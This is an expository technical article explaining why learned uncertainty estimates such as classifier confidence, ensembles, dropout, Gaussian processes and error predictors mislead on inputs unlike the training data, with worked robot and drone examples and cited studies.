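# Why learned uncertainty estimates fail on unfamiliar inputs, and how data collected in deployment helps

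## Learned uncertainty estimates and inputs unlike the training data

Many machine-learning systems give both an answer and a measure of how far to trust it. The measure may be a percentage next to a label, an error bar around a distance, or the output of a separate network that predicts mistakes. An *uncertainty estimator* is any learned part of the system that supplies such a measure. Engineers fit it to data, as they do the model, so it too can be wrong on inputs unlike that data, which are often the inputs on which the model fails.

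A small wheeled robot can find obstacles with two cameras mounted side by side. Its software matches points in the left image to points in the right and computes each point's distance from the offset between them. On wet or polished ground, many of those points belong to reflections, and their computed positions lie far from the ground plane. *Indoor Obstacle Discovery on Reflective Ground via Monocular Camera* (2024) describes this problem for indoor floors. At a puddle, the software may therefore mark an obstacle where the robot could drive straight through. In *IVOA*, Rabiee and Biswas (2019) added a second network that predicts, from the left camera's image alone, where the stereo software will err. On an image with a puddle, it correctly predicted false obstacles at the reflections. However, their robot had recorded wet surfaces as well as dry ones, and the training set covered every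 type of terrain in the test set. Without the wet runs, there would be much less reason to expect the same result. *Introspective Perception for Mobile Robots* (Rabiee and Biswas, 2023) says that the second network in a later version is itself prone to errors on inputs outside its training distribution.

If the training data contained no puddles, a model's uncertainty about a puddle is *epistemic*, meaning that it comes from missing knowledge and more data could reduce it. Uncertainty is *aleatoric* when it comes from noise or missing information in the input, as when low sun on the water washes out the pixels. More training images will not restore that information. In *A Survey of Uncertainty in Deep Neural Networks*, Gawlikowski, Tassi and colleagues (2021) attribute aleatoric uncertainty to measurement, including low image resolution and false labels. They classify uncertainty from gaps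 in the data, or from a badly chosen network structure or training procedure, as epistemic.

### The kinds of estimator

The simplest estimator is a classifier's own confidence. A classifier computes a raw score z for each class, and the softmax function converts these scores into positive numbers that sum to one by dividing exp(z) for each class by the sum of exp(z) over all classes. The largest of these numbers is the confidence. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks, 2016) used it as a baseline for detecting both errors and unfamiliar inputs. The confidence has no training target of its own and results from training on the class labels.

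For a numerical output such as depth, a network can learn to output both a mean μ and a variance σ². Training minimises ½ ln σ² + (y − μ)² / 2σ² over examples with known answers y. A larger σ² reduces the second term but increases the first, so the loss is lowest when σ² matches the average squared error for inputs of that type. The learned variance therefore measures aleatoric uncertainty, the noise in the training answers.

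Monte Carlo dropout estimates epistemic uncertainty. Dropout switches off randomly chosen units of a network during training, mainly to prevent overfitting. The Monte Carlo version keeps dropout active at prediction time, runs the same input through the network repeatedly, and uses the spread of the outputs as the uncertainty estimate. In *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift*, Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis (2026) ran 100 passes per input on small networks. Rabiee and Biswas ran three on a large stereo network because each pass takes computing time. The network is trained on the ordinary labelled examples.

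To build a deep ensemble, engineers train several networks on those same examples, each from different random starting weights, and treat their disagreement as epistemic uncertainty. Lawal and colleagues trained five. If each network also outputs a variance, the total variance is the average of those variances (the aleatoric part) plus the variance of the networks' means (the epistemic part).

Gaussian processes start from a probability distribution over possible functions. A formula called the kernel sets how strongly the outputs at two inputs are correlated, usually based on the distance between the inputs. Training examples narrow the distribution near their inputs. With common kernels, the error bars widen farther from the training examples, by an amount that depends on the kernel and not on any data from the new region. The computation needed for exact results grows with the cube of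 the number of training examples, which makes the method hard to use on large sets of images.

Conformal prediction adds uncertainty intervals to an existing model's predictions. In its basic form, an engineer sets aside some labelled examples, records the model's absolute error on each, finds the value q that about 95% of the errors do not exceed, and attaches ± q to every later prediction. On average, at least 95% of these intervals will contain the true value, whatever the model, provided that the new examples are *exchangeable* with the held-out ones, meaning that shuffling the two together leaves their joint probability unchanged. This guarantee no longer applies when conditions shift, because the new examples are then not exchangeable with the held-out ones.

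Finally, an *error predictor* is a separate model that learns from a first model's recorded mistakes. The puddle network is an example. It learned which image patches went with false or missed obstacles, using reference answers from a depth sensor on the robot. Conformal prediction also uses recorded errors, but in its basic form it computes one interval width for all inputs, whereas an error predictor learns how the errors depend on the input.

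### Covariate shift, conditional shift and extrapolation

Under *covariate shift*, the distribution of inputs x changes, but the relation between an input and its correct answer y, p(y | x), stays the same. *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics* (Sinha, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a delivery drone that flies at night with a vision model trained on daytime images. The drone's camera now produces different images, but the correct label for any given image has not changed.

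Under *conditional shift*, p(y | x) itself changes, even where the inputs look familiar. Suppose someone knocks the robot's stereo cameras and turns one of them by a degree. The same pair of images now corresponds to a different distance, though both images may look normal. Lawal and colleagues studied this problem in a real sensor. They trained models to convert the readings of a low-cost air-quality device into carbon monoxide levels, using data from before December, and tested them through the winter. For each input, at most 1.6% of the winter readings fell outside the earlier range, but the season and the ageing of the sensor had changed which carbon monoxide level a given reading corresponded to.

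*Extrapolation* is prediction for inputs outside the range of the training data. A model trained only on drone images taken below 50 metres extrapolates when the drone climbs to 120 metres. Extrapolation can be the extreme case of covariate shift. At night, the model extrapolates if its training set has no night images, and faces a milder shift if it has a few. An engineer can reweight the training data to count night images more heavily only if it includes some. Reweighting inputs cannot correct a conditional shift, even when night images are available.

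For images, the word "range" needs a careful definition. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) cites earlier work on high-dimensional data showing that even ordinary test images almost never lie between the training images in the geometric sense. By that definition, a vision network extrapolates nearly all the time. The term is usable if we measure range along one physical variable, such as altitude, temperature or speed.

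### Why "out of distribution" has no single definition

An *out-of-distribution* (OOD) input, in the usual loose sense, comes from conditions that the training data did not represent; its opposite is *in-distribution*. Sinha and colleagues observe that there is no generally agreed precise definition, and that authors often leave theirs implicit. For example, Guérin and colleagues brightened the test images of a standard ten-class image set in steps, and a classifier's accuracy fell from 94% to 80%, then 55%, then 38%. No step is an obvious border between in-distribution and OOD. Even at the first step, the images differ from the training data, but the classifier still gets 80% of them right.

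Sinha and colleagues distinguish *distributional shift* from *functional uncertainty*. Distributional shift means that the test data come from a different probability distribution than the training data. It describes populations, so it suits questions about averages, such as how much accuracy a fleet of drones will lose in a new country. Functional uncertainty concerns the limits of one particular model's competence, including which individual inputs an operator can rely on it to handle. Even without distributional shift, a model may still fail on rare inputs because its finite training set had too few of them. Competence also depends on how the model is used, so the measure of it can be as generic as prediction error or as specific as how well a drone lands.

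A rainy month shifts the data for every robot on the campus. Depending on its software, a robot's depth estimates may fail at puddles, but this matters only on some routes.

### Measuring an uncertainty estimator

The following invented example has ten depth estimates. Each comes with a stated chance of being within 1 metre of the true depth and a stated 95% interval, both calculated from the same bell curve. An error of more than 1 metre counts as a failure.

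| Estimate | Stated chance of being within 1 m | Stated 95% interval | Actual error | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | ± 0.76 m | 0.2 m | no |
| 2 | 98% | ± 0.84 m | 0.3 m | no |
| 3 | 97% | ± 0.90 m | 0.1 m | no |
| 4 | 96% | ± 0.95 m | 0.6 m | no |
| 5 | 95% | ± 1.00 m | 0.4 m | no |
| 6 | 94% | ± 1.04 m | 1.6 m | yes |
| 7 | 93% | ± 1.08 m | 0.7 m | no |
| 8 | 92% | ± 1.12 m | 2.1 m | yes |
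| 9 | 91% | ± 1.16 m | 1.1 m | yes |
| 10 | 90% | ± 1.19 m | 3.0 m | yes |

*Calibration* is how closely stated confidence matches observed accuracy. The ten estimates have an average stated confidence of 94.5%, but only six are right. Evaluators usually group predictions by confidence and check each group separately. Here, the five most confident estimates average 97% and are all right, while the other five average 92% and only one is right, so the overconfidence is in the second group.

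*Coverage* is the share of true values that fall inside the stated intervals. Seven of the ten true values do, so coverage is 70% when it should be 95%. (Estimate 9 is a failure, but its interval is just wide enough to contain the true value.) Coverage is easy to inflate by widening the intervals. Intervals of ± 100 metres would contain every true value but be useless, so evaluators also report interval width.

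*Negative log-likelihood* (NLL) is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the estimator gave to what actually happened. Lower is better. In estimate 1, the estimator gave the correct outcome a probability of 99%, so −ln p is 0.01. In estimate 6, the estimator gave the failure a probability of only 6%, so −ln p is 2.81. The average over the ten estimates is 1.03. For a continuous quantity, p is a probability density, which can exceed one, so NLL can be negative.

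Calculating precision and recall requires a threshold for raising a warning. *Precision* is the share of warnings that are real failures, and *recall* is the share of failures that trigger a warning. If a confidence of 92% or below triggers a warning, estimates 8, 9 and 10 do so, giving a precision of 100% and a recall of 75%. At 94% or below, there are five warnings for four failures, so precision drops to 80% and recall rises to 100%. Published figures can mislead when they average over failures and successes. Rabiee and Biswas list a precision of 0.99 and a recall of 0.50 for a version of Monte Carlo dropout that, by their own account, flagged almost nothing as a failure. These figures are consistent with such an average, since a detector that never warns has a recall of 0 on failures and 1 on successes, which averages to 0.5.

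*AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, doesn't require a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen failure gets a higher warning score than a randomly chosen success, and random guessing gives 0.5. The four failures and six successes in the table make 24 pairs. The failure has the lower confidence in 23 of them, all except the pair of estimates 6 and 7, so the AUROC is 23/24, or about 0.96.

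The estimator has an excellent AUROC but is poorly calibrated. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so squeezing them all into the band from 90% to 99% does not lower it. A robot set to stop whenever confidence fell below 50% would never stop. Conversely, an estimator that assigned 60% confidence to every estimate would match the observed rate exactly and achieve a better NLL, 0.67, but its AUROC would be 0.5 because it could not distinguish one estimate from another.

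Real estimators show the first pattern. Under the most severe shifts that Lawal and colleagues tested, the interval widths of deep ensembles still tracked the size of the errors, with a median rank correlation of 0.65 across datasets, but intervals meant to cover 95% of true values covered 60% on average. Widening all the intervals by the same factor could restore coverage without changing their order, but choosing that factor would require errors measured under the new conditions. Lawal and colleagues did not test whether errors from the old conditions would be enough.

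### Detecting unfamiliar inputs and detecting failures

*OOD detection* means deciding whether an input is unlike the training data, and *failure detection* means deciding whether the model's output on that input is wrong. Guérin and colleagues define a model's scope as the set of inputs on which its output matches the truth. A perfect failure detector flags every input outside that scope, while a perfect OOD detector flags every input outside the training distribution. Retraining the model changes its scope but not what an OOD detector should flag, which depends only on the task and the training data.

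Both kinds of mismatch can occur with the robot. Rabiee and Biswas found that dark edges at the bottom of walls were one of the two main sources of error for their stereo software, along with reflection and glare. Such edges are common in buildings, so an ideal OOD detector would not flag them, and the robot would act on a wrong depth. Conversely, a new carpet pattern may be absent from the training data yet cause no error, so an OOD alarm would stop the robot unnecessarily.

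Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that doubt about which label fits an input is different from doubt about whether any label fits. A single score cannot be relied on to measure both. For a classifier trained on cats and dogs, a blurred animal that could be either is in-distribution but uncertain. An airplane is out-of-distribution, but it may share the features that separate cats from dogs, and the classifier then labels it with high confidence.

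Guérin and colleagues conclude that evaluators should score safety monitors on the model's actual errors. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (2022) makes a similar criticism of OOD research, much of which states failure detection as its purpose but tests against an "outlier" label that is unrelated to the classifier. This is a strong argument about scoring, but OOD detectors can still be useful. In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), Dario, Chenevier and colleagues study runway detection for landing aircraft and treat OOD status as at best a rough proxy for error. They still use an OOD monitor alongside a failure monitor and a monitor for specified operating conditions, such as weather and position, because they argue that each covers risks the others miss.

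The two tasks share metrics, but the scores mean different things. In OOD detection, AUROC measures how well an estimator separates unfamiliar inputs from familiar ones, rather than failures from successes, so a score of 0.9 on one task isn't equivalent to 0.9 on the other. Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026), in *probly*, tested many estimators on both tasks using a large set of photographs. An ordinary single network was highly competitive at withholding the answers most likely to be wrong, but deep ensembles and several other methods clearly beat it at picking out images from very different sources.

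## Why uncertainty estimates go wrong away from the training data

Training lowers a loss that has one term for each training example. An input far from all the examples has no term in the loss, so nothing in training corrects the uncertainty estimate there. The estimator still returns a number, because it is a formula that accepts any input. That number depends on design choices such as a network's activation functions or a Gaussian process's kernel.

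*Exactness at Inference* (2026) explains that a neural network divides the space of inputs into regions and applies a simple function, often a straight line, in each. Nothing creates further boundaries beyond the data, so the outermost regions extend without end, and the network continues whatever function fitted the last examples. More data from the same range do not change this. In one demonstration, small networks learned y = x² between −3 and 3. As the number of training points grew, the error inside that range fell almost tenfold, but the number of straight pieces hardly changed. Past x = 3, the outermost piece continues with a slope of about 6. At x = 6 it reaches roughly 27, whereas the true value is 36.

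### Classifier confidence

The same continuation affects a classifier's confidence. Many networks use the ReLU (rectified linear unit), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Each hidden unit is either on or off at a given input, and for a fixed pattern of on and off units, the network is a linear function plus a constant. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) uses this to prove that confidence approaches certainty along almost every straight line outwards.

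In their proof, Hein and colleagues multiply an input by larger and larger factors, which moves it along a straight line. There are finitely many on-off patterns, so the line crosses finitely many regions. Each region is convex, meaning that it contains the straight segment between any two of its points, so the line cannot leave a region and return. The line therefore eventually enters a region that it never leaves. There, every class's raw score changes at a constant rate. Unless two classes tie exactly, one score outgrows all the others, and the softmax function turns the widening gap into a confidence that approaches 100%. The theorem assumes that no two classes have identical weights in any region, and they consider a violation hardly imaginable in a normally trained network.

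Suppose a classifier has two classes, A and B, and the score of A exceeds that of B by 0.8t at distance t along such a line. The confidence in A is then 1/(1 + exp(−0.8t)), which is 0.69 at t = 1, 0.98 at t = 5 and 0.9997 at t = 10. If the training data end at t = 1, the rise from 0.69 to 0.9997 comes entirely from the slope of 0.8, which training fitted to examples nearer the origin.

Rescaling the scores does not remove the problem. A common correction for overconfidence divides all scores by a constant, called the temperature. With a temperature of 4, the classifier in the example still reaches a confidence of 0.9997, but at t = 40 instead of t = 10. Rejecting low-confidence answers also fails, because the answers far from the training data have high confidence.

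Pixel values have a fixed range, so t cannot grow without limit for photographs, but this gives little protection against high confidence on noise images. Hein and colleagues took images of random noise and multiplied each by the smallest factor that brought the classifier to 99.9% confidence. The median factor was 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits and 8.1 for one trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. When they forced the scaled images back into the valid pixel range, each of the four ordinary networks tested still gave at least 98.7% of them a confidence above 95%. However, noise images are much stranger than anything a camera normally records.

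Not every classifier becomes highly confident far from its training data. A radial basis function network computes its scores from an input's closeness to stored training points, and each point's contribution shrinks towards zero with distance. Far from all the points, every class has a score near zero, so the softmax function gives each of K classes a probability near 1/K. Hein and colleagues also proved this result, which shows that high confidence on distant inputs comes from the ReLU design and not from learning from data as such.

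### Ensembles and dropout

Deep ensembles do not solve the problem, even though their networks start from different weights and so could extrapolate differently and disagree. In *Know Your Limits*, Ulmer and Cinà (2021) examined what happens when one feature of an input, such as a single measurement in a patient's record, grows without limit. Each member of the ensemble eventually enters an outer region of its own, where its class probabilities settle at fixed values, so any measure calculated from those probabilities must settle too. They proved this for the highest average probability, the variance between members, the entropy of the average prediction and the mutual information, a standard measure of epistemic uncertainty. The result also covers Monte Carlo dropout, where each pass through the network acts as a member. These estimators therefore give the same level of confidence across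 a vast area where they have no data.

That level depends on how the members happen to extrapolate. The following example compares two ensembles of three networks. The members' score differences between classes A and B are 0.5t, 0.8t and 1.1t in ensemble 1, and −0.5t, 0.8t and 1.1t in ensemble 2. The gap is the difference between the members' highest and lowest confidence in A.

| Distance t | Ensemble 1: mean confidence in A | Ensemble 1: gap | Ensemble 2: mean confidence in A | Ensemble 2: gap |
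|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.13 | 0.61 | 0.37 |
| 5 | 0.97 | 0.07 | 0.68 | 0.92 |
| 10 | 0.998 | 0.007 | 0.67 | 0.99 |

In ensemble 1, the members agree more closely as the input moves away from the training data, so the estimated epistemic uncertainty falls when it should rise. Ensemble 2 gives a useful warning because one member happens to have a slope of the opposite sign, but its mean confidence settles at two thirds and is about the same at t = 10 as at t = 1,000. If both ensembles fit the training data equally well, an engineer cannot tell which one they have by testing on similar data.

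The theorem has exceptions. It assumes that, in the outer region, every class score changes with every input feature, but about 6.3% of the points in one of Ulmer and Cinà's plots did not meet this condition. Uncertainty can also stay high along a boundary between two classes, and an ensemble may detect unfamiliar inputs well where its members' boundaries spread apart. In Ulmer and Cinà's tests on artificial two-dimensional data, the wide areas of constant uncertainty were less apparent for an ensemble trained with a method that encouraged its members to differ. Ulmer and Cinà left open whether the proof extends to GELU, a smooth alternative to ReLU that behaves the same way for very large inputs.

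For numerical outputs, the disagreement between ensemble members can grow with distance from the training data, but its size may be arbitrary. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) derives this exactly for a linear model with more weights than training examples. Training changes the weights only along directions that occur in the training inputs, so the weights keep their random starting values along all other directions. For a new input x, let r be the length of the part of x in those other directions, and let α be the standard deviation of the starting weights. The variance between members is then α²r². If the true weights come from a bell curve with standard deviation τ, the correct variance is τ²r². The ensemble's variance is therefore (α/τ)² times the correct one, and engineers choose α to make training work well. If α is a tenth of τ, the variance is a hundred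 times too small. Young's simulated ensembles of 256 members matched the formula with a median error of 1.9%.

In this linear case, the ensemble still ranks inputs correctly because r² appears in both formulas, but the scale of its uncertainty estimates is wrong. Lawal and colleagues found the same pattern in their deep ensembles. Young's formula may explain it, though the networks in those ensembles were not linear.

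Members may also compute nearly the same function despite having different weights. *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (2026) found this in graph neural networks, which make predictions for linked items such as the sensors on a road network. The members agreed even under covariate shift, where their errors grew, and the ensemble improved the negative log-likelihood by less than 3%. Averaging over more networks does not fix this. *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles* (2024) measures the disagreement between the averages of several ensembles. This disagreement vanishes as each ensemble grows, because the averages approach the same limit.

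All these results arise because neither ensembles nor Monte Carlo dropout explicitly compares a new input with the training inputs. *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026) points this out for networks that replace engineering simulations. Disagreement among predictions is an indirect sign of unfamiliarity, so whether it works has to be checked on each task.

### Learned variances and error predictors

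A network that outputs a variance σ² learns it from its errors on the training examples. Away from those examples, it extrapolates the variance as it does any other output. Suppose that a ReLU network outputs ln σ² for a drone's depth estimates and that its training data end at an altitude of 50 metres. If ln σ² happens to fall by 0.3 per metre at that edge and keeps falling at that rate, the error bar at 70 metres is 5% as wide as at 50 metres. If ln σ² happens to rise by 0.3 per metre instead, the error bar is 20 times as wide. Neither figure is based on errors measured above 50 metres. *Robust uncertainty estimates with out-of-distribution pseudo-inputs training* (Segonne, Zainchkovskyy and Hauberg, 2022) reports a milder version on artificial data, where the learned variance levelled off at an arbitrary value outside the data.

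An error predictor extrapolates in the same way, and it can also underestimate errors on new inputs of a familiar kind. The easiest errors to collect for training it are those that the first model makes on its own training set, which training has already reduced. A large network may fit its training examples almost perfectly, and an error predictor trained on those errors will then predict errors near zero everywhere.

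*DEUP* (Lahlou, Jain and colleagues, 2021) addresses this defect with a method called Direct Epistemic Uncertainty Prediction. An engineer trains the main model on one part of the data, records its errors on held-out examples, and fits the error predictor to those errors. The predicted error includes aleatoric uncertainty, so the method subtracts an estimate of it. If the expected squared error of a depth estimate is 0.25 m² and repeated measurements of the same point have a variance of 0.04 m², the epistemic part is 0.21 m². Without a noise estimate, the engineer can use the whole predicted error as a cautious upper estimate of epistemic uncertainty.

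This definition covers a type of error that ensembles miss. If every member is too simple for the task, or shares the same bias, the members will agree on a wrong answer. The recorded error is still large, so an error predictor can learn from it.

When there are few examples, setting some aside can leave too little data for training. Lahlou and colleagues also describe a procedure like cross-validation, which splits the training set into parts, trains a temporary model on all but one of them, records that model's errors on the remaining part, and repeats this with new splits. For images, they split by class, so a temporary model might be trained without any pictures of ships and then tested on them. The error predictor can then learn from errors on unfamiliar inputs without any data from outside the training set.

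They also gave the error predictor additional inputs, mainly the variance of another model at x and an estimate of how dense the training data are near x. In their tests, x alone was not enough. A plausible reason is that a rule such as "errors are larger where data are sparse" can carry over to a new region, unlike a rule tied to particular values of x.

The measured benefit is moderate. Lahlou and colleagues trained classifiers on CIFAR-10 and tested them on SVHN, which contains photographs of house numbers. The rank correlation between predicted uncertainty and actual error was 0.43 for their method, 0.38 for a deep ensemble and 0.29 for Monte Carlo dropout. Their method and the ensemble both had an AUROC of 0.93 for telling the two sets of images apart.

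Direct Epistemic Uncertainty Prediction did much worse in a later comparison. *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk* (Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues, 2026) took the inputs of 13 real datasets and generated the answers from known random functions with known noise, so that the correct uncertainty could be calculated at every input. It then compared 17 methods with these correct values. Rank correlations with the correct epistemic uncertainty ranged from 0.16 to 0.69, and Direct Epistemic Uncertainty Prediction was one of the two worst methods. The noise may be part of the reason. Lahlou and colleagues could ignore it for clearly labelled photographs, but in noisy numerical data a single squared error is a poor estimate of the expected error at that input. Held-out errors also come only from conditions that the engineer has sampled. Leaving out a class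 can imitate the arrival of a new class, but not of fog if none of the images contain it.

### Gaussian processes and decision trees

The kernel of a Gaussian process sets how fast its error bars widen away from the data towards the *prior*, the spread the model assumed before it had any data. With the widely used squared-exponential kernel and a single noise-free training example, the standard deviation at a distance d from the example is s√(1 − exp(−d²/ℓ²)), where s is the prior standard deviation and ℓ is the kernel's length scale. For a drone 20 metres above the highest training altitude, a length scale of 10 metres gives 99% of the prior standard deviation, but a length scale of 40 metres gives only 47%.

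Engineers usually fit the length scale to the training data, so it describes how quickly the output varies at altitudes the drone has already flown. The output may vary at quite a different rate higher up. In tests by Lawal and colleagues, the kernel that looked best on the training data changed coverage beyond the training range by up to 0.47, sometimes raising it and sometimes lowering it.

A Gaussian process with a fixed kernel computes its error bars from the training inputs but not the training answers, so a surprising answer does not widen them. Lahlou and colleagues show this with a Gaussian process fitted to data on either side of a gap. Its error bars in the gap were far too narrow to contain the true curve, yet adding five more points shrank the error bars to almost nothing everywhere.

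A decision tree compares input values with fixed thresholds and gives the same output for all inputs that end in the same group. If the highest altitude threshold is 46 metres, the tree treats altitudes of 51 and 120 metres alike, provided that the other inputs are the same. The prediction and the interval around it therefore stay constant above 46 metres, so the interval does not widen as altitudes get further from the training data. Lawal and colleagues observed such constant intervals in the tree-based methods they tested. Averaging over many trees does not help, since each tree's output is also constant beyond its own outermost threshold.

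### Feature collapse and distance-aware networks

Gaussian processes work poorly on raw images, because the distance between two lists of pixel values is a poor measure of how similar the images are. Two photographs of the same empty corridor may differ in most of their pixels if the camera has moved slightly. Engineers therefore use a deep network to convert each image into a shorter list of numbers, its *features*, and apply the Gaussian process to those. This fails if the network gives an unfamiliar image the same features as a familiar one. The Gaussian process then reports low uncertainty, because the image's features are close to those of training examples. *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty* (van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues, 2021) studies this failure, called *feature collapse*.

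Ordinary training encourages feature collapse, because a network that separates cats from dogs doesn't need a feature for an airplane's wings. The combined model's training objective encourages it further, because it not only rewards a good fit but also includes a penalty equal to the log determinant of the matrix of similarities between the training features. This determinant shrinks towards zero as the features line up or move closer together, so the network can lower the penalty by compressing its feature space. In an example with two classes of points on a plane, van Amersfoort and colleagues found that an unconstrained network squeezed the whole plane onto a single line, and a point that had been far from both classes landed on top of the training data.

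Van Amersfoort and colleagues' remedy is to make the network *distance-aware*. *Worst-Case Distance-Aware Error Bounds for Neural Networks* (2025) defines this property as uncertainty that always increases with an input's distance from the training inputs. They approximate it by combining two measures. Each block of the network adds a correction g(x) to its input x instead of replacing it, and spectral normalisation limits how much g can stretch distances. If g changes by at most a fraction a of any change in its input, with a below 1, the block cannot map two different inputs to the same point.

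The constraint appeared to have a large effect. One method for combining networks with Gaussian processes had an AUROC of 0.498, no better than guessing, at separating CIFAR-10 from house numbers without the constraint, and 0.959 with it. Another improved from 0.876 to 0.958. However, the constrained and unconstrained versions also used different network architectures, so the constraint may not account for the whole difference. Wizgall and colleagues ran a cleaner test, retuning eight kinds of network with spectral normalisation and, as a control, with another strong form of regularisation. For the four methods that estimate uncertainty from a single network's features, spectral normalisation raised the rank correlation with the correct epistemic uncertainty by 0.10 to 0.11, and the control raised it by at most half as much. Ensembles and dropout did not benefit, since they use disagreement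 between predictions rather than distances between features.

The guarantee weakens as networks get deeper. *Developing Distance-Aware Physics-Constrained Probabilistic Frameworks for Industrial Prognostics* (2025) gives bounds for a chain of n blocks, after which the distance between two inputs is between (1 − a)ⁿ and (1 + a)ⁿ times the original. With a = 0.5, three blocks may shrink distances to an eighth, and ten blocks may shrink them to about a thousandth, which in practice is collapse. These are worst cases, and trained networks usually keep more of the distance.

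The way a model approximates a Gaussian process also affects its uncertainty estimates away from the data. The spectral-normalised neural Gaussian process (SNGP) replaces the exact calculation with a linear model on a fixed number of random features. With enough training examples, the uncertainty in a linear model's weights shrinks towards zero, and so does the uncertainty in its output everywhere. Van Amersfoort and colleagues demonstrated this on a one-dimensional problem with a gap in the data. The error bars in the gap were wide with 1,000 examples, but with a million examples, none of them in the gap, they were as narrow as those next to the data. Their own model avoids this by summarising the data with a small set of representative points, which preserves the behaviour of an exact Gaussian process.

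Even a perfectly distance-aware estimator responds only to an input's distance from the training data, and an input can be unfamiliar in other ways. Wizgall and colleagues trained their methods on measurements of white wines and tested whether the epistemic uncertainty was higher for red wines. Across all the wines, SNGP had an AUROC of 0.976. When they compared only red and white wines that were equally far from the training data, SNGP dropped to 0.547, close to guessing, and the deep ensemble did best with only 0.666. These red wines still had unusual combinations of properties, and a classifier trained on both types could tell them apart with an AUROC of 0.954. SNGP had been one of the two best methods when the estimates were compared directly with the correct uncertainty, so neither it nor the deep ensemble can replace the other.

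Designers can also add distance to a confidence score by hand. *NeuralFoil* (2025), a tool that predicts the airflow around wing sections, calculates how far an input lies from the average training input, relative to the spread of the training data. It subtracts the square of this distance from the raw score before converting the score into a confidence between 0 and 1. The square eventually outgrows any linear increase in the raw score, so the confidence must approach zero far from the data, though it may rise first. For example, if the raw score for an input t were 0.8t and the distance t/3, the confidence would be 0.67 at t = 1, 0.77 at t = 5, and 0.04 at t = 10. The guarantee does not cover inputs that are only moderately unusual, as many are in practice.

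The size of an error depends on both the distance from the training data and how steeply the true function changes. The worst-case bounds in *Worst-Case Distance-Aware Error Bounds for Neural Networks* therefore require a limit on that steepness. If a depth error can grow by at most 0.1 metres for each metre of altitude, a drone 20 metres above its training range has at most 2 metres of additional error. But the data cannot establish that limit for altitudes at which nobody has flown, so it has to come from physics or an assumption.

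### Training on artificial inputs

If estimators fail because the training loss has no terms for inputs away from the data, engineers can add such terms. They generate artificial inputs outside the data, often called *pseudo-inputs*, and train the estimator to be uncertain about them. Hein and colleagues did this with noise images. Half of each training batch was labelled photographs and half was noise, and they trained the network to give every class equal probability on the noise. In a stronger version, they first altered each noise image within set limits to make the network as confident as possible, then trained on the altered image.

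The table gives the average confidence of their CIFAR-10 networks. With ten classes, the lowest possible value is 0.10. CIFAR-100 is a similar collection of small photographs with different classes.

| Test images | Ordinary training | Training with noise images | Training with altered noise images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Noise | 0.83 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Noise altered to raise confidence | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.11 |
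| House numbers (SVHN) | 0.80 | 0.33 | 0.26 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.76 |

As the results on house numbers show, the effect can extend to images quite unlike the noise. But confidence did not change at all on photographs that resemble the training set (last row), and a robot in a new building is more likely to encounter such images than noise. The theorem about ReLU networks also still applies after the training. The CIFAR-10 network trained on altered noise reached 99.9% confidence when the researchers multiplied noise images by a large enough factor. The median factor needed rose from 8.1 to 45.3 with the training, but for a network trained on CIFAR-100 it stayed at 9.9.

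Segonne and colleagues worked with networks that output a variance and chose their artificial inputs more selectively. They started from real training inputs and moved them step by step towards areas where the data are sparser. In a simple regression problem, artificial inputs just outside the data were enough to control the variance much farther out. They also trained the predictions before adjusting the variance. Earlier methods trained both together on artificial inputs, which made the predictions worse. The procedure needs an estimate of where the data are dense, and a poor estimate may put the artificial inputs in unhelpful places.

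*Optimal Transport-Induced Samples against Out-of-Distribution Overconfidence* (2026) further refines the choice of inputs. It finds places where a mathematical map between distributions is discontinuous, generates inputs near them, and again fills half of each batch with those inputs. The error rate on CIFAR-10 test images rose from 5.8% to 7.5%, whereas Hein and colleagues had found almost no loss of accuracy in their experiments.

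Engineers must also decide how uncertain the estimator should be about the inputs they choose. Segonne and colleagues matched the variance outside the training data to the uncertainty observed within it. This is a sensible default, but it does not measure the error outside the data. For example, an artificial image of a wet floor has no recorded depth error unless someone also simulates the cameras and the stereo software.

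### Why conditional shift leaves no trace in the input

Distance-aware networks and artificial inputs both depend on the input looking different from the training data. In a pure conditional shift, the mix of inputs stays the same and only the correct answers change. An estimator that calculates its uncertainty u(x) from the input x alone therefore gives the same values before and after the shift. If the model is accurate in one case and wrong in the other, u(x) must be misleading in at least one of them. This holds for any u, however large the network or the training set.

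After someone knocks the robot's stereo cameras, for example, an ensemble, a variance network and a Gaussian process will all still give the uncertainty that was right for the old camera position. Methods that correct for covariate shift also miss this kind of change. Weighted conformal prediction weights each held-out error by the ratio of its input's frequency in the new conditions to its frequency in the old ones. If the mix of inputs stays the same, every weight is 1 and the intervals do not change. Lawal and colleagues confirm that the method cannot detect conditional shift.

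Many real shifts change the inputs as well as the answers. Engineers can also add an input that reveals the change, such as the date or the age of a sensor. If the training data ended in November, the estimator can then flag a December reading as unfamiliar, but engineers still can't tell whether the error is small or large without reference measurements from December.

Young gives an example in which the missing information is a single bit. There are two places, and all the training data come from place 0, where the labels are coin flips. At place 1, every label equals the same hidden bit. Examples from place 0 carry no information about this bit, so even a million of them leave the uncertainty about place 1 unchanged, while one labelled example from place 1 removes it. More data can reduce this kind of epistemic uncertainty only if they come from the place the model is uncertain about.

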